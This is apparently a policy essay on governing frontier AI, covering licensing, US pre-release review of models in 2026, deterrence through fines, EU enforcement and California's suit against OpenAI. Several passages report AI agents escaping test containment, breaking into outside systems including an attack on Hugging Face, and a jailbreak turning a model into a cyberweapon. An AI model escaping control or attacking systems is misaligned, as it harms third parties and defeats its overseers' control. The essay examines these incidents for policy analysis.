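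A technical standard from February 2024 sets numerical pass marks for the tests. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including political subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy. It draws at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The regulator announced that 302 services had registered by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year.

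China's experience shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services before release if it has a clear test. But the test mostly measures what a chatbot will write. A pass mark of 90% may be adequate for offensive remarks, but it would be useless for instructions for making a pathogen, because an attacker could ask again. The system also does little about a model that escapes during training, since it applies to services for the public.

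Loesel fears that American officials could follow the same path. They might begin by asking a company to prove that its model will not help hackers, then ask why the model disagrees with government policy. This is a serious risk in any system where an official can withhold a company's revenue. A law could reduce it by listing the permitted grounds for refusal, excluding political opinions from those grounds, and requiring officials to publish their reasons. These protections depend on courts willing to enforce them.

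### Objections to licensing

Guha and colleagues doubt that officials could write a good test for a model whose uses nobody can list in advance. Advocates can reply that a licence need not certify every use. An agency could begin with a few severe dangers and leave medical or legal uses to the regulators of those fields. This reply is fairly convincing for security and known weapons risks, but much weaker for hidden objectives, where an agency would have to rely partly on external restrictions on the model.

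*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) argues that malicious developers would ignore the rules and that falling training costs would soon make enforcement impossible. The cost of training an image classifier to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. The paper concludes that licensing would gain a few years at most, unless governments adopted drastic surveillance.

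A few years could still be valuable if people used them to strengthen defences against cyberattacks or improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Carpenter and Ezell also note that the largest training runs need so much computing power that data centres may be able to detect them. Licensing therefore looks feasible for the most advanced models at any given time, but not as a way to keep a particular capability scarce permanently.

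Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies, and that a security flaw in one widely used model could then affect thousands of products. This is in some tension with the claim that nobody could enforce a licence, but both could be partly true if law-abiding small companies gave up while criminals carried on. Guha and colleagues give a discouraging comparison from medicine, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new treatment to market at $1.141 billion. Large companies can also use strict rules to keep competitors out, and Axios expected Amodei's proposal to attract that accusation (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

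Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers. Compute thresholds would help more, because a company that can afford a frontier training run can usually afford the tests. But the rules could gradually spread to companies that can't afford them. A legislature could require an independent review of the threshold every year and charge fees in proportion to revenue.

Open-weight models are harder to license because officials cannot recall the copies once a developer publishes the weights. This strengthens the case for review before publication, but it limits what one country's licence can do. Citizens could download a model from a foreign developer that never applied for a licence. The government could reduce the model's use by forbidding large companies to host it, but an attacker with enough computing power could still run it privately. A licensing agency should therefore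 judge an open-weight release as if every safeguard in the model could be removed, and rely on international agreements or other defences for models released abroad.

In the United States, a licensing requirement might also conflict with freedom of speech. Courts there are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government forbids speech in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly and that the censor, not the exhibitor, must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. If courts treated the release of a model in the same way, they could shift the burden of proof from the developer to the government, which would remove the difference between licensing and a power to block.

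*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that licensing could survive a court challenge even if the First Amendment covers language models, because its procedures give developers enough legal protection. Fast decisions and appeals would help. Licensing would also be easier to defend if it regulated what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer without human help, rather than the opinions it expresses. But instructions for making a weapon are both words and a dangerous capability, so it is uncertain how courts would separate the two.

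Delay does harm even when the agency makes the right decision. Guha and colleagues cite median FDA review times of 2.8 years for drug applications between 1986 and 1992, and 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018. Researchers suspected that the FDA had saved time partly by accepting weaker evidence. A ten-month wait for a license could leave a model out of date before anyone could buy it, and could force hospitals or software defenders to keep using worse tools.

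A legal deadline would help, but the law must also specify what happens if officials miss it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory government evaluation in which the evaluator cannot block a release, and the developer can go ahead if the evaluation is late. The strength of such a rule depends on how many evaluators the agency has. There are roughly five frontier developers. If each released four models a year and each review took six weeks, the agency would have two or three reviews open at a time, which looks manageable. The law could allow one short extension for a stated safety concern, then require a decision that the developer could appeal.

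### Alternatives to permission in advance

A government could instead let companies release models freely and stop them when evidence of danger appears. This avoids delaying safe models and lets officials learn from real use. It works best when developers run models on their own computers, because they can then cut off access, as Anthropic did within hours of the export-control order. It fails for published weights, and it does not undo harm that has already happened.

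Under American law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, but officials who want to stop the deal must generally go to court. A similar rule for AI would be a compromise, giving officials time to test a model without making every developer prove that its model was safe. The government would still bear the burden of proof, so the rule would work well only if officials had full access to the model and could extend the wait when a developer withheld evidence.

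Another alternative, proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), is for governments to set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators, which would compete to develop cheaper and better methods. One might rely on automated monitoring and another on inspections. The government would check their results and could take away the licence of any that failed. This goes further than accrediting auditors, because the private regulators would write and enforce detailed rules as well as check compliance.

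The proposal could ease the government's shortage of expertise and let methods change faster than statutes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops the idea for frontier developers. But companies would choose and pay their regulators, much as the plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors, and companies might prefer the most lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield answer that private regulators should not compete on how well they meet public goals, because the government would enforce the same results for all of them.

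That answer works when the government can measure the results. With self-driving cars, it could count crashes per million miles and remove a private regulator whose clients' cars crashed too often. With catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics, officials could not wait for the harm to occur. They would have to judge private regulators by indirect evidence, such as how well their clients' safeguards withstood attack, and would need many of the same tests as a licensing agency. Hadfield and Clark (2023) accept in *Regulatory Markets* that their approach will not suit every circumstance. It seems more promising for common, measurable harms than for deciding whether a company may release its most dangerous model.

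## The US government's review of models before release in 2026

No American law requires developers to get permission before they release a model. In the summer of 2026, federal officials nonetheless took two models off the market, delayed a third and decided which customers could use them first. They relied on voluntary agreements, trade law and informal requests.

### From voluntary tests to an executive order

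On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements let officials learn what a model could do, but the announcement mentions no power to stop a release.

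Officials began to want a larger role in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes this as a turning point for an administration that had rescinded President Biden's AI order on its first day. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's abilities, so withholding Mythos was no longer enough to contain the risk.

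President Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but called it off about three hours before the ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on fears that voluntary review would become de facto licensing, with developers needing official approval in practice although no law required it. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model. One critic pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would have had about six models under review at any time if each review took 90 days, compared with two if each took 30.

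Trump signed a revised version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer give the government such a model for up to 30 days and then work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

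Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, though they are often misread as coming before its public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can have exclusive access to the model and gives no criteria for choosing them.

A president can use an executive order to direct how federal agencies use their existing powers, but generally needs a statute to impose new duties on private companies. This order names no such statute, so Just Security expects that courts would quickly block a permit system that rested on the order alone.

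### The export-control order

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a brief in a later lawsuit. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it cut off all users.

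Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software or technical information leave the country. It also covers "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The department usually makes such rules through a public process, but it can impose a requirement immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter. Rozenshtein notes that the department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

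Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for the second ground.

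The department used these powers in new ways. Earlier controls had covered a model's weights or source code, while this one treated the model itself as controlled technology. The department also treated remote use as an export, although it had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreigner.

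In January the House had passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the department already had that power. Rozenshtein still considered the legal framework plausible on its face, and strongest when applied to the weights. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when customers use a model, so a control limited to the weights would mainly have affected the company's foreign staff, including some of the researchers who might have fixed the problem.

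The two sides disagreed about how serious that problem was. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner (reportedly Amazon) had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that made the model usable as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

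S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Outsiders cannot judge that evaluation without seeing it. Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with its hacking filters off, and the model attacked real targets. This result makes the government's concern more credible, but it does not show that the jailbreak in June was as effective as turning off the filters.

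On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and address them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026), 19 days after the order.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June gave access to about 20 partners. Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving customers individually, according to Quartz (2026).

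Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's situation. But the company also objected to it, saying that such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to Cybersecurity Dive. The administration cleared a wider release by 8 July, and GPT-5.6 became public the next day, 13 days after the limited launch.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. They went through it with invited companies at the White House on 4 August but decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on the meetings, who said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the government's 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit their own employees'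 access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

Like a release licence, this framework would probably have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The limits on employees cover internal use, but only for models a company submits and only during the review. Open-weight models are exempt. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, points out that this leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer anyway, but the exemption is harder to justify for American open-weight models, because they can't be recalled once released.

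On 1 September Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The two sides reached an agreement later that month. In early November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce the key documents after the agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of the 30 records it withheld. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and 28 are messages telling developers which trusted partners could use a covered model before release.

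Those messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving customers five weeks before they finished the framework and continued for weeks afterwards. The remaining record is a draft of the executive order from May, the only document the government identified as covering its legal authority.

| Step | Legal basis | Could the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary agreements with each developer | Yes |
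| Executive Order 14409 | The president's authority over federal agencies; no specific statute named | Yes |
| Letter to Anthropic | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Only by risking civil and criminal penalties |
| Request to OpenAI | None made public | Formally, yes |
| August framework | None made public | Formally, yes |

### Was it a licensing system?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. Londoño (2026) reaches much the same conclusion in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, which seldom agrees with the Center about regulation.

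Kessler's testimony supports them. A congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, and Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". If Sacks's account is accurate, Anthropic refused a request before it received the order. OpenAI received a request about two weeks later and had good reason to treat it as more than a suggestion.

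The term "de facto licensing" fits the release of GPT-5.6, since officials decided who could use the model first and when everyone else could. It fits the industry as a whole less well, because makers of open-weight models are outside the framework and companies with less advanced systems probably are too.

A real licence also protects the company that holds it. Anthropic tested Fable's safeguards with the US government in the weeks before launch, but the government restricted the model soon afterwards. Developers therefore had some of the burdens of licensing without an approval they could rely on.

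Londoño argues that this makes the arrangement worse than an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which would have to give technical reasons and allow appeals. The comparison of procedures is fair, but a permanent agency would probably review many more models, and some developers might prefer an occasional improvised intervention.

Informal requests are also difficult to challenge. Section 5(c) of the executive order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and a company that has agreed to a request has no decision to appeal. The export-control letter was harsher, but people could contest it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

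The government's emergency order in June can reasonably be defended, because a model that can find unknown software flaws could cause serious damage within days, and Congress had not passed a law designed for such cases. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. This defence applies less well to the secrecy that followed, because by August officials had had two months to write a standard and they chose not to publish it.

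### Speed, secrecy and favouritism

The government acted far faster than a drug regulator, restricting Fable for 19 days and GPT-5.6 for 13, whereas a standard drug review takes months. It saved time partly by skipping safeguards. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter to Anthropic, because such letters do not require it. Anthropic's customers, who numbered in the hundreds of millions by the company's account, had no time to prepare.

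Export controls gave officials strong leverage, but partly by accident. They apply to foreigners, so an American company could in principle keep selling a restricted model to Americans. The letter amounted to a general recall because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. A developer that had verified its users' nationality might have kept much of its business. A law written for dangerous models could restrict the risky use directly, whoever the user was.

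Officials have some good reasons for secrecy. If they published a hacking benchmark, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments could learn which abilities American agencies consider most dangerous. The government also says it derived the names of trusted partners from confidential customer lists. But as Protect Democracy points out, the executive order called for only the benchmark to be classified. The criteria for choosing partners and the steps of a review would be much less useful to an attacker, and several companies have already seen the framework. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, accepted that some parts of the framework might need to stay secret but asked Trump to publish the standards and requirements.

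Secrecy makes suspicions of favouritism more likely and harder to disprove. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the company was still fighting the designation in court when the June letter arrived. According to Rozenshtein, the Defense Secretary celebrated the restrictions, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. But hostility to Anthropic cannot explain why officials restrained OpenAI two weeks later. Officials still treated the two companies differently, giving OpenAI a request before its launch and Anthropic an order after its launch.

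The choice of trusted partners creates another opportunity for abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election and refusing the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public might never find out if it did. Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge that early access could also matter for security, because organisations without it may be less prepared for new kinds of cyberattack.

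Semafor reports concern in the industry that smaller companies left out of the briefings may not volunteer for reviews they know too little about. Nolan adds that customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", although developers of open-weight models are exempt and so avoid the delay.

### Users outside the United States

Foreign users stood to lose the most from these decisions, though they had the least influence over them. Anthropic restored some access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, but only for a set of American organisations. OpenAI complained that limiting GPT-5.6 kept its best tools from "global partners" as well as from Americans. Businesses abroad learned that they could lose access to an American model within hours because of a letter they had no part in. Some may choose open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once a user has downloaded them. Many of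 the best open-weight models are Chinese, so export controls could push customers towards models that American officials cannot restrict.

The consequences for foreign governments are less clear. In August, people briefed on the framework could not tell Axios whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing models with other governments as an unresolved issue. The outcome could affect safety testing, because the UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. If American rules delayed the institute's access to future models, developers would lose some of their most experienced outside testers just before release, when a warning would be most useful.

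## Enforcement: detection, penalties and courts

Federal officials could restrain Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 because they already knew about the models in question. Under most rules on frontier AI, by contrast, the company acts first, and an authority can punish it later if the authority learns of a breach and can prove it. Such rules protect the public only if the prospect of punishment changes what the company does beforehand.

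### When a penalty deters

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker, who published it in 1968. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that an authority detects and punishes the breach, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose a developer would earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model early, without the tests that its safety framework requires. A single $1 million fine would not deter it, because it would be $99 million better off even if it were certain to be fined. If the maximum fine were instead 3% of yearly turnover, a developer with a turnover of $30 billion could be fined up to $900 million. A fine of that size would deter the developer once the chance of detection passed about 11% (100 ÷ 900).

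Fines set as a percentage of turnover deter companies less when they sell little. At 3%, a developer with turnover below about $3.3 billion would pay less than $100 million, which could not outweigh a gain of that size even if detection were certain. A young laboratory with large investors and few customers may be in this position and may also have the strongest reasons to hurry.

Courts can also make a company give up its profits from a breach. This is fair, but it deters poorly by itself, because the company keeps the profits whenever it escapes detection and so still gains on average. If a breach earns $100 million and has an 11% chance of detection, the court would have to add a penalty of about $800 million to the repayment to cancel the expected gain.

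The formula leaves out companies' concern for their reputation and staff, and the possibility that executives misjudge the chance of detection. Courts seldom impose the maximum fine, so F is usually smaller than the statutory maximum. The gain from staying ahead of rivals could also be far more than $100 million.

### The maximum fines

| Law | Maximum fine | Who brings the case |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Attorney General |
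| RAISE Act (New York), from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

The American fines suit some breaches better than others. A company that skips a quarterly summary saves little more than staff time, so a $1 million fine is probably enough to make it file. The same fine is far too small to deter a false statement that protects a valuable release. A prosecutor could try to count many violations, but more than 100 would have to be detected to outweigh the gain in the example.

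Illinois's SB 315 could do more to raise the chance of detecting a breach than to raise the fine for one. From 2028 it will require yearly audits, which will give outsiders a regular chance to notice a breach. Neither California nor New York requires such audits.

The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a developer for negligent as well as intentional breaches. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds, which include breaking the Act's main rules, supplying misleading information and refusing to give officials access to a model. Without the last two, a developer that expects to be found in breach of the main rules could gain by hiding the evidence.

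### The EU AI Office's first cases

The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

The EU's AI Office began by sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The office has also opened channels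 for complaints and whistleblowers, which should help it learn of breaches that no company would report.

The office then looked more closely at OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report recounted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every instance in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result. The Commission's independent scientific panel contributed some of the questions.

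These incidents may fall outside the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin cites lawyers who argue that this exemption covers them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from a test. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as the planned testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an escape fits that definition poorly.

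The Commission has a stronger argument about GPT-5.6 than about OpenAI's experimental model. GPT-5.6 went on general sale two days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so if OpenAI was also selling it in Europe, the company would find it hard to call the model pre-market research. If the research exemption covers the experimental model, which did most of the damage, European officials have the least power over models when they are most dangerous, before release, and only legislators could change that.

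A developer that refuses to answer while lawyers argue about the exemption still risks a fine. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a developer for the refusal alone. So far, the Commission has announced only requests to developers of general-purpose models, not fines.

Staffing limits how much the office can do with the answers. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, little more than one for each company that received a request. Those employees must also evaluate models and write guidance, while a large developer can assign several lawyers to a single reply.

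### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The state's emergency office had already concluded that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two much older and broader laws on its title page rather than SB 53.

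The first is the state's unfair competition law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI promised close monitoring and secure test environments, then broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The second is section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with the rights or safety of the whole community. The alleged nuisance is OpenAI's practice of testing dangerous models without adequately protecting other people's computers.

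The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew of. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the figure is right, it matters for detection, because the state learned the total by investigating, not from the reports that SB 53 requires, and the public had heard of only a few such incidents.

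California wants civil penalties, the profits from the practices it calls unlawful, and a court order changing how OpenAI works. According to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards. A judge may accept that the problem is difficult because other laboratories share it, but that does not answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

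The deception claim looks safer, since a court can compare what OpenAI said with what it did. The nuisance claim is less predictable. California courts accepted such a claim against companies that had promoted lead paint, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid maker in 2021. OpenAI could argue that a single attack, now over, is not a continuing nuisance, which is presumably why the complaint emphasizes the other incidents so heavily.

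The older laws could also cost OpenAI more than SB 53. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. In a case about the marketing of surgical mesh, California courts counted individual misleading communications, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million. Counting misleading statements to OpenAI's users in a similar way could produce a larger penalty than any available under SB 53. But nobody can predict the penalty in advance, so it is a poor guide for a company deciding how much to spend on safety.

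Other states are using general laws too. Boone counts at least eight that had already sued OpenAI over harm to users of its chatbot, and the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack in August. States can bring such suits without a new statute, but the suits come after the harm and can take years, by which time the model in dispute may be obsolete.

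### New York City's audit law

The frontier laws are too new to measure how well companies obey them. New York City's Local Law 144 is an older test of a similar idea. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of it, and notify applicants. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

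To examine compliance, Lucas Wright and co-authors had 155 student investigators look through the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 may not have broken the law. The city defined a covered tool as one that substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and it left employers to judge whether theirs did. An employer that posted nothing might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might be ignoring the law, and an outsider could not tell which. Wright and co-authors call this "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the published audits showed selection rates above the 80% warning level used in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results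 may have decided that they did not have to publish.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, faulted the city department in charge of enforcement as well. The Comptroller reported that the department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

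In the formula, F was tiny and p was close to zero. Frontier laws avoid part of this problem because compute and revenue thresholds leave a company less room to decide that it is exempt, but each developer still decides whether an event counts as an incident. An enforcement agency that waits for complaints is also likely to fail here, because the public can't see a company's internal tests any better than job applicants can see a hiring algorithm.

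### Promises that a company can withdraw

Companies sometimes set themselves stricter rules than the law requires. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards did not keep up with the models' dangers, regardless of what competitors did. The third version of the policy, published in February 2026, removed that commitment.

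Anthropic gave several reasons for its new policy. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Testing had also proved less decisive than it had hoped, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the strongest security measures looked unachievable for one company alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds published safety goals and regular risk reports.

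The argument about competitors is serious, since a pause by one company might achieve little. But it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and the main change since then was that the promise had become harder to keep. Voluntary commitments are weakest in that situation, because the only penalty for withdrawing them is damage to the company's reputation, which a company may well accept when the alternative is falling behind. To Anthropic's credit, it changed the policy openly instead of quietly ignoring it.

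State law does only a little to make a pause credible. AEI praises mandatory transparency partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments, but a developer can avoid a fine for breaking its framework by rewriting the framework first. A legislature would have to set the condition for a pause and apply it to every frontier developer at once to make the pause credible. That would also answer Anthropic's objection about acting alone, at least for companies within the legislature's jurisdiction.

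### Federal or state enforcement

The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced on 23 July 2026 with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would cover developers that spend substantial sums on AI research and development, and their duties would grow with their size. The spending test would cover a laboratory that spends heavily but sells little, which faces lighter duties under California's revenue threshold. The bill requires model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the audits, and that this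 is the first time it has backed a federal requirement of that kind.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a rival bill in September. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A daily fine grows while a breach continues, so it gives companies a reason to end a breach as well as to avoid one. At the maximum rate, one violation would cost about $91 million a year, and a company that gained $100 million from it would lose money after 400 days. The fine for a week-long breach would be less than $2 million.

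The bills' supporters disagree most about preemption, where federal law overrides state law. The FRONTIER Act would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Congress has resisted broader attempts at preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, 36 state attorneys general opposed another preemption clause, this time in a defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). ARI (2026) and its allies wrote to the Senate in September to ask for a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further.

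Companies can fairly complain that duplicate state reports take up the time of scarce safety experts. The main argument for state enforcement is that it makes breaches more likely to be detected. If three authorities each had an independent 5% chance of discovering a breach, the chance that at least one would discover it would be about 14% (1 − 0.95³). In the example with the $900 million fine, a 14% chance would deter the breach, while 5% would not. The real benefit is smaller because the authorities would read many of the same reports. But having several enforcers also helps when one lacks the money or will to act, as New York City's did.

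Uniform rules can have more than one enforcer. Congress could write one national standard and let state attorneys general sue under it, as it did for children's online privacy. This would remove most of the duplication and keep the extra chances of detection. It would not satisfy states that want stricter standards, and it would leave them worse off if the federal standard were weaker than their own laws. Any preemption should probably wait until a new federal body has the testers and investigators to replace what California and New York are building.

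### Liability and insurance

Liability lets people who have suffered harm sue for compensation. It doesn't depend on inspectors, because victims have their own reasons to find out who was responsible, and it covers harms that legislators didn't think to list. The EU is extending it to AI through a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, so an injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was negligent. But the directive compensates only individuals, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

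Causation is often the hardest thing to prove in a liability case against a developer. If a criminal used a model to plan an attack, the developer could argue that the criminal caused the harm, or that another model would have given the same help. The victims would need logs that only the developer holds. Reporting rules and audits make liability more effective because they create records that a court can order the developer to produce.

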